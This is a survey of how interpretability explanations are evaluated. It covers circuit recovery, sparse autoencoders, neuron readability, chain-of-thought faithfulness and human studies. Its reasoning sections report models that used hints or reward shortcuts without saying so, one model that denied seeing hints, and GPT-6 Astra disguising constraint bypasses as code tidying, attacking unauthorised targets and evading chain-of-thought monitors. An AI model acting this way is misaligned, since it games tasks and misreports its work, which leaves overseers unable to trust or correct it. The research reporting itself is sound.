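Suppose the score is how strongly the model favours valid years over invalid ones. The full model scores 5.0, the fully ablated model 1.0 and the circuit alone 4.4. The circuit therefore recovers 3.4 of the 4.0 points lost to ablation, or 85%. The share can exceed 100% if the rest of the model suppresses the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. The unexplained part may matter a good deal for safety, since the parts of the model outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

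A high share can also come from a weak comparison. Researchers use the same formula for autoencoders, putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and measuring its loss, or prediction error. For example, an autoencoder might raise the loss from 1.5 to 2.0. If setting the activations to zero would raise it to 11.5, the autoencoder's recovered share is 95%. If replacing them with averages would raise it only to 4.0, the share is 80%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the drop in performance in terms of computing power, which makes a recovered share of 95% much less impressive. With one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted, a model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

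Swapping is the most demanding of the three tests. Researchers run the model on the sentence about 1732 and on another that starts in 1785, then copy the circuit's activations from the second run into the first. If the circuit carries the starting year, the model should now prefer numbers above 85, although the sentence still says 1732. This is stricter than ablation, which shows only that the model's output is disrupted, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to predict a particular new answer by luck. In a related test, causal scrubbing, researchers swap in activations from inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation. If only the last two digits are supposed to matter, activations from a sentence about 1632 should not change the answer.

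Researchers trace some circuits through a substitute model, so these circuits also need to be checked against the original. Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method, replaces the original model's MLPs with sparse approximations, which makes the resulting graph easier to read. The approximations can leave out part of the original mechanism, so a circuit that passes every test in the substitute may still describe the original model incorrectly.

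### Scoring a written description

Researchers can test a description of a feature by using it to predict where the feature will be active. One language model is given the texts that activate the feature most and writes a description, such as "mentions of Colorado". A second model is given only the description and some new text, and predicts where in that text the feature will be active. The description is scored by how well these predictions match the feature's real activity.

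Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, scored descriptions of single neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using the descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description usually only has to get the general topic right. Passages about Utah, for example, would be a harder test of a description that mentions Colorado. In a stricter test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activity with what a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, though only where the neuron was strongly active. AI agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions hold beyond the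 examples they came from.

An explanation of a neuron can score well on average and still miss something the neuron rarely does. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that usually has to do with Colorado but occasionally with tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would be right nearly every time, but it would miss the exceptions, which matter to an investigator looking for rare dangerous behaviour.

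These scores also measure little of what a neuron does once it is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards "John", both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John.

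### The framework of Barez, Wu and colleagues

Because each test leaves something out, Barez and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that researchers report results on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between a component's score and the change when researchers ablate it |
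| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Recovered share, or the share of inputs on which the parts have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, other settings or a reworded input? | Overlap between the features from separate training runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Ablation, isolation and swaps, with other tasks as controls |
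| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model's outputs |

Many methods estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Testing every connection in a large model takes at least one run per connection. Edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it can be inaccurate when components interact.

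The framework is mainly useful because it makes selective reporting harder. An autoencoder can score very well on completeness and badly on stability, so a paper that reports only completeness will make its results look better than they are. Barez and colleagues also want comparisons with simple baselines, such as random directions and single neurons. They acknowledge that the choice of measures and passing scores is partly arbitrary, that results depend on the task, and that running every test may take too many resources for large studies. Experiments with people are especially slow.

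### Random networks, unstable features and rival circuits

Researchers have also applied a version of the randomisation test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders find readable features even in networks with random weights, and the usual overall scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has captured anything the model learned. One likely reason is that text itself has structure, which random weights largely preserve. A "French" feature may reflect the French words in the input rather than anything the model learned about French. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned calculations, but a readable description is not enough to identify them.

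Features also change from one training run to the next. When researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for safety work because if an investigator finds no feature for deception, another run might have produced one. Keeping only the features that recur across several runs makes the findings more reliable but probably discards many of the rare ones.

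Several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Automatic Circuit Discovery, a common search method, works backwards from the output and cuts one connection at a time, restoring it only if the cut changes the score by more than a set threshold. The result depends on the threshold and the order of the cuts. For example, a model might have two attention heads, A and B, either of which can produce the right answer alone. The search removes whichever head it tries first, because the score doesn't change, and keeps the other. The resulting circuit therefore contains only A or only B, and either version recovers 100% of the behaviour. A developer who disabled the head in one of these circuits would leave the behaviour intact, because the other head can still produce it.

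A perfect recovered share therefore shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but does not show that the full model relies on it. Redundant pathways of this kind are common in real networks. Ablating A and B together would reveal the redundancy, but researchers would be unlikely to try this unless they already suspected it.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Much of this trouble comes from the second network, so it would help to read the first network's neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, and traced circuits through them. Using neurons doesn't require reconstructing the model's activations, and the neurons stay the same when someone retrains an autoencoder.

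The argument became a public dispute in October 2026, when Cammarata claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence. In *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The last layer of the same image model had seemed almost entirely unreadable, but Cammarata found 99–100% of its neurons easy to interpret after retraining the model with ordinary design improvements and the same size and data.

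Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself". Watching a neuron grow during training makes such a link believable, but people are good at finding links after the fact. It would help to run a blind test in which raters see real neurons mixed with artificial ones that combine two unrelated uses, and try to tell them apart. Cammarata concedes that the figure changes with the thresholds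 and should not be taken as precise. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together.

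Shone and Dunlap's evidence from November is more careful, but it addresses a different question. A neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activity, so they looked at what it adds as well as what activates it. They read the additions with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

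A neuron fails this test only if it adds unrelated concepts at once. It could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, by switching from positive to negative activity, and still pass. The 1% figure therefore doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey found noisy enough to need an improved version.

Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, there might be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues, who accept that some neurons are polysemantic, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's specialised blocks, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose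 from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A circuit for one narrow behaviour can be far smaller, but the trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to read a whole frontier model neuron by neuron.

The choice of texts may matter as much as the choice of unit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for gibberish or for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Descriptions that work on ordinary text could fail on the inputs safety investigators care about.

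Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, researchers can read the neurons directly but will still need something like a sparse autoencoder for the information that passes between them.

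## Do language models' stated reasons show how they reached an answer?

Interpreting a model's neurons takes specialists and access to its internals, but anyone can read a reason written in English. A language model generates text one token at a time, based on the text before it, so an explanation written after the answer cannot have affected that answer. The explanation may still be accurate, since the model can draw on some of the internal activity that produced the answer.

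A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer, but it doesn't always. The answer may be almost entirely determined before the model writes any reasoning, in which case the reasoning justifies a conclusion the model would have reached anyway.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before responding, often give a separate explanation in the response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about cases where the two differ. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues found the chain of thought may be more faithful than the explanation.

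### The hint test

The hint test plants a known cause, like the experiment with a trigger word in a Llama model. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Only cases where the model switches from another answer to the hinted one count. The score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought mentions that the hint played a part.

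Suppose a model gives an answer other than C to 1,000 questions. With the hint, 200 of its answers change to C, and 54 of those 200 chains (27%) mention the professor. However, models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so some of the 200 would have changed without the hint. If another 40 answers change to the two remaining options, about 20 each, chance probably accounts for about 20 of the changes to C too. A chain need not mention a hint that had no effect, so a fairer figure is 54 out of 180, or 30%.

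Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions but gave other reasons for it in their chains of thought. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

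Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and published the results as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, like the professor's opinion or a visual mark beside one option. Others were things a developer would very much want to hear about, such as a message giving the answer and stating that it came from unauthorised access to a system. After a correction for chance like the one above, the chains mentioned the hint this often:

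| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Unauthorised access only | 41% | 19% |

Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When the researchers trained a Claude model further, rewarding it only for correct answers, its score for mentioning the hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. They also trained models in six artificial environments where a planted shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

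Reasoning models still seem to do better than others. *Lie to Me* describes a study that found three of them (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1) substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one type of hint, in which somebody suggests an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes some reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one, which is more worrying than just failing to mention the hint.

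Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem on standard benchmarks without hints. One sign of it is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes would explain the two answers better than either argument does. Models trained to reason did this less than others, but they were not entirely faithful.

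### Leaving something out and making something up

The main objection to the hint test is in the title of a 2025 paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization*. A chain that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Suppose the hint causes the model to examine option C more closely, and the model then works through a real argument that leads it to choose C. Every step in the chain would describe something that affected the answer, but the chain would fail the hint test because it left out the hint.

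This objection is a good reason not to read a score of 25% as "three quarters of the reasoning is fake", but a weaker reason not to use the test for safety. If a model used stolen information and its chain leaves that out, the chain won't help an investigator discover the theft, even if every sentence in it is true. Researchers now use a separate term, monitorability, for the extent to which someone reading the chain can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* reports earlier work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between families of models.

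If a model writes that it is using an answer it should not have, that is strong evidence that it is, although people can misread such remarks. The absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that it isn't, because at the rates Chen and colleagues measured, most chains of thought from models that had used a hint gave no sign of it.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A second test measures whether the stated reason helps someone predict the model's behavior. Someone reads the model's answer and its reason, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The researcher gives the model the changed question and compares its answer with the prediction.

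Suppose a language model refuses a woman a loan and gives as its reason that her debts exceed 40% of her income. A researcher then lowers the debts in her application to 20% of her income and changes nothing else. A reader who believes the stated reason will predict approval. If the model refuses her again, the reason was at best incomplete. If the researcher restores the original debts and changes only her neighbourhood, and the model then approves her, the stated reason looks false.

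The choice of changed questions decides how much the test can find. If people in the applicant's neighbourhood tend to have larger debts, "her debts are too high" will predict the model's decisions about real applicants fairly well, even if the model uses only the neighbourhood. The test therefore has to include cases where debt and neighbourhood would lead to different decisions, such as an applicant from the same neighbourhood with small debts.

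It also needs a comparison, because people can guess many answers from common sense. If readers predict 70 of 100 new answers correctly without the reason and 82 with it, the reason added 12 correct predictions out of a possible 30, so reporting only the 82% would overstate how much it helped.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2023 paper by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 help a reader predict the models' answers to other questions. For example, if a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and it probably won't. The researchers scored explanations on how many different questions they let a reader make predictions about, and on how often those predictions were right. The predictions were often wrong, and they were no more accurate when people found the explanation more plausible.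 Both models are now old, so the low accuracy may not apply to current ones. The lack of a link between plausibility and accuracy is the more interesting result, since readers mostly have to judge an explanation by how plausible it seems.

Unlike the hint test, this one works equally well on explanations written after the answer, and it measures something a loan officer or a developer could use directly. But neither test measures what happens inside the model. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who say that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

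### Tasks that need written reasoning

The best argument for reading chains of thought anyway is that models need them for difficult work. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculation steps before producing the next token. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can do internally, the model has to write part of the plan down.

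Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The models could often still reach the right answer, which suggests that they did not depend on the text but doesn't prove it, since a model might also notice a planted mistake and correct it without saying so. How much the models depended on their reasoning also varied a lot from task to task. *Lie to Me* concludes from this line of research that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together, rather than being a fixed property of the model.

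Chen and colleagues found that chains were less faithful on harder questions. Compared with MMLU, the rate on GPQA was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1. This seems to contradict the argument that models have to write down what they are doing when a task is difficult, but the hints in that study were easy to use however hard the question was. A model could copy "the answer is C" without any working, so it had no need to write about it.

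Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this explanation in a 2025 post called *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. They repeated the hint test with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The chains then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. I find this the most convincing evidence for reading chains of thought, but it supports the practice only for catching misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning. The chain may not reveal a bias against a neighbourhood or a tendency to agree with the user, because these take almost no reasoning.

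The argument also rests on a quantity that can change, namely how much a model can do without writing anything down.

### The decline in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing. These include tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, so the model can't write its working in the answer instead. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have risen about tenfold with Astra.

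Anthropic has seen the same trend. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Access to Mythos is restricted, but the finding presumably also applies to the publicly available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

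OpenAI measured how informative Astra's chains of thought are separately from its ability to work without one. Astra performed a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done. Some of the tasks were a modern form of the hint test, in which the monitor had to say whether a hint or some other planted change had influenced Astra's answer. Others asked which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

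When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, which left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly disappeared among longer chains of equal length. This is only partly reassuring, because users set a model's effort level, not its chain length. At medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than its predecessor's, and the monitor scored lower on Astra in almost every task.

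In two sets of tasks, the gap remained even in long chains. One of them, Health Queries: Patient Opinion, presumably adds a patient's view to a medical question. The addition shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave what looked like an independent rationale. Turpin and colleagues described this behaviour in 2023, and it still appears in Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026. Astra's final answers on these questions acknowledged the added material more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a patient reading the response could learn more about the influence than a monitor reading the reasoning. Across all the tasks, a monitor that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, while one that saw only actions and outputs did better. OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to quirks of the tests.

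On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code tidying, which made the evidence harder to recognise. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate. The monitor also misread some of GPT-5.6 Sol's chains as suspicious because they contained hacks that the model had tried and then undone.

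In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. OpenAI says the finding comes from tests in which Astra was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. This understates the problem, because the results above come from tests without that request. OpenAI adds that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require, so the argument from necessity holds for now, but over a smaller range of tasks.

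OpenAI is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its chains of thought. Training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks is an obvious possible cause, because it could teach the model to write acceptable chains without changing what it does. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind directly, and it has largely ruled out changes to the model's architecture. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to work without writing out its reasoning. If the two increases have a common cause, leaving the chain of thought ungraded may not be enough to keep it informative.

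Investigators still learn a lot from these texts. When the AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises, its chains of thought showed that it often considered which targets it was allowed to attack before attacking ones it was not. Without the chains, the investigators could have taken some of those attacks for honest mistakes. But developers can no longer rely on the chain of thought alone, and both companies are also working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic has already found signs in Claude's internal activity that it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this.

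## How do researchers test whether an explanation helps people?

Loan officers who are given a perfectly faithful explanation of every score could still approve the same bad loans as before. Faithfulness tests can't detect this because they don't involve loan officers. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels by how closely the test resembles real use.

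At the most realistic level, the intended users do their real work with the system. For example, some loan officers could decide on applications with explanations and others without, and the bank could compare how many bad loans each group approved. This tests the benefit directly, but specialists' time is expensive and a loan can take years to go bad. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output. At the lowest level, researchers measure a proxy for quality, such as the size of a decision tree, without involving participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model. It may also be acceptable when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical.

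A cheaper test is useful only if its results predict those of more realistic tests, and researchers can check this only by running both.

### How often researchers test with people

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, reported that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) had validated their methods with people. The underlying paper, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as 128 (also 0.7%).

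The 18,254 papers came from a Scopus search for English-language papers and preprints whose title or abstract contains "XAI", or a word like "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". The search excluded reviews, but it would include a paper that predicts crop yields and adds a SHAP chart without claiming to offer users a new kind of explanation. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific uses of explanations may not need such tests, but think these are a small minority.

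The 0.7% is also probably too low because the team read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They did not search for "user study", so a paper that used only that phrase would count as untested. Of the 237 relevant papers, 54% had tested with people. An earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found that one in five had done so, which is probably a better estimate for papers that propose a method.

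Suh and colleagues point out that even if the search had missed nine out of ten human tests, the share would still be only 7%. Many of the tests they read were also weak. Some did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, or compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output, is a popular measure because the predictions can be checked against what the model actually does. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts the output after an input has been changed, as in the loan example with altered debts.

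These tests are easy to get wrong. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone asked to predict that output can copy the estimate. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) therefore used a forward test in which the cases explained to people were different from the cases they were tested on. Students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The gain in accuracy measured how much the explanations helped, though seeing the examples a second time could also have helped a little.

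The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, a student who ignored the model and gave the true answer would correctly predict an 80% accurate model's answers 80% of the time. They also required a prediction for every case, so a method could not score well by covering only a few.

Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in any test. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on a table of personal records, and explanations based on a similar known case raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Students rated a combination of methods among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy. With only 32 students, most estimates had a margin of error of about 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

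In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI judges, which are much cheaper than people. Across explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger judge and 31 for the weaker one. A researcher who had used only AI judges would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people. Whether explanations help or hurt can also depend on the judge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from specially trained models helped weak AI judges but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

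### Asking people what they think

Satisfaction and trust scales ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this system", usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A good scale uses several statements, because the answers to a single statement cannot show whether that statement measures what the researcher intended. For example, *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) started with 60 statements and kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

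The researchers then used the new scale with 200 people and a system that classifies the sentiment of text. Adding explanations changed how predictable people felt the system was, but not how well they predicted it. When the researchers made the system more random, people predicted it less well but did not feel that it had become less predictable. People who gave higher ratings on the scale did predict the system better, so the ratings have some value. But people with more trust in the system predicted it less well.

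Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people, and the correlation does not measure whether the advice they followed was right.

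*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both ratings and simplified tasks with a more realistic task. Participants saw 24 photographs of food, and a simulated AI assessed whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and each participant saw both types of explanation. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 65 people saw the answer and its explanation, then judged the fat content themselves.

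| | Predicting the AI's verdict | Judging the fat content |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People who judged the food themselves preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught far more of the AI's errors when shown the similar plates. A designer who followed their ratings would have chosen the less safe explanation. People who did the prediction task happened to prefer the similar plates, but their accuracy scores showed no difference between the two types.

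Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is that people have to make the effort to study an explanation when predicting the AI's verdict, but can ignore it when making their own decision. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which also makes them pay attention, 8 preferred the similar plates. The differences in trust are small, but the researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. Judging fat from a photograph is still very different from making a decision with real consequences.

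### Following right and wrong advice

The most direct measures of reliance count how often people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80. Without explanations, she follows 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the 10 wrong answers she rejects also count as correct, and she scores 70 + 10 = 80. With explanations, she follows all 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and scores 80 + 4 = 84.

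| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the AI is right on 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Overreliance (wrong answers followed) | 50% | 80% |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 12.5% | 0% |
| Score when the AI is right on 50 | 68.75 | 60 |

The last row assumes that the AI is now right only half the time, perhaps because the bank has started lending to a new kind of customer, and that the person still follows right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Her score is 0.875 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 68.75 without explanations and 1 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60 with them. Explanations improve her score only if the AI is right in more than about 71% of cases. She might notice the AI's decline and become more careful, but convincing explanations could make the decline harder to spot.

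The score also counts all mistakes equally. At 80% accuracy, she rejects 10 fewer right answers with explanations but accepts 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.67 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, she does more harm with explanations despite her higher score.

Researchers need to report results for correct and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them).

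Following right advice does not necessarily mean that the advice helped, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 had people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. This makes it possible to calculate two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

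- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

In the example, suppose the person alone would correctly answer 60 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. Without explanations, she switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own in 10 of the 12 where only she is right. With explanations, she switches in all 20 but keeps her own answer in only 4 of the 12. Relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 100%, and relative self-reliance falls from 83% to 33%.

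Real experiments can show the same split. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

Asking people for their own answer first makes them think about the case before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which this alone improved decisions, so results from such studies may not apply to an office where the AI's answer is already on the screen. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers.

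### What participants could have known

An answer can turn out wrong even though the person made the best choice available. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. In their hypothetical study, people use an AI's delay predictions to decide whether to book flights. The participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late or exactly what its stated confidence means. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the chance that a particular flight will be late, so the researchers cannot treat every booking of a delayed flight as overreliance.

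Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Only 7 rewarded participants using the same scoring rule that was used to judge them. Practice may have improved since then.

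This criticism changes what the 80% overreliance in the 100-case example means. If the person knows only that the AI is right on 80 cases and has no way to tell which, her best strategy is to follow it every time, which would make her overreliance 100%. The wrong answers do just as much damage, but telling her to think harder won't help if nothing on the screen shows which ones are wrong.

The experiments are still partly valid despite this criticism. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations and those people do better than people who don't see them, the explanations caused the improvement, regardless of what the participants knew.

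*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes estimating how much an explanation could help before testing it. Researchers calculate how well a perfect reasoner would do with the information on the screen, then measure how well people do without explanations. The gap between the two is the room for improvement. An explanation computed only from the input and the prediction adds no information for a perfect reasoner who already has both. It can therefore help people only by getting them to make better use of what they already have.

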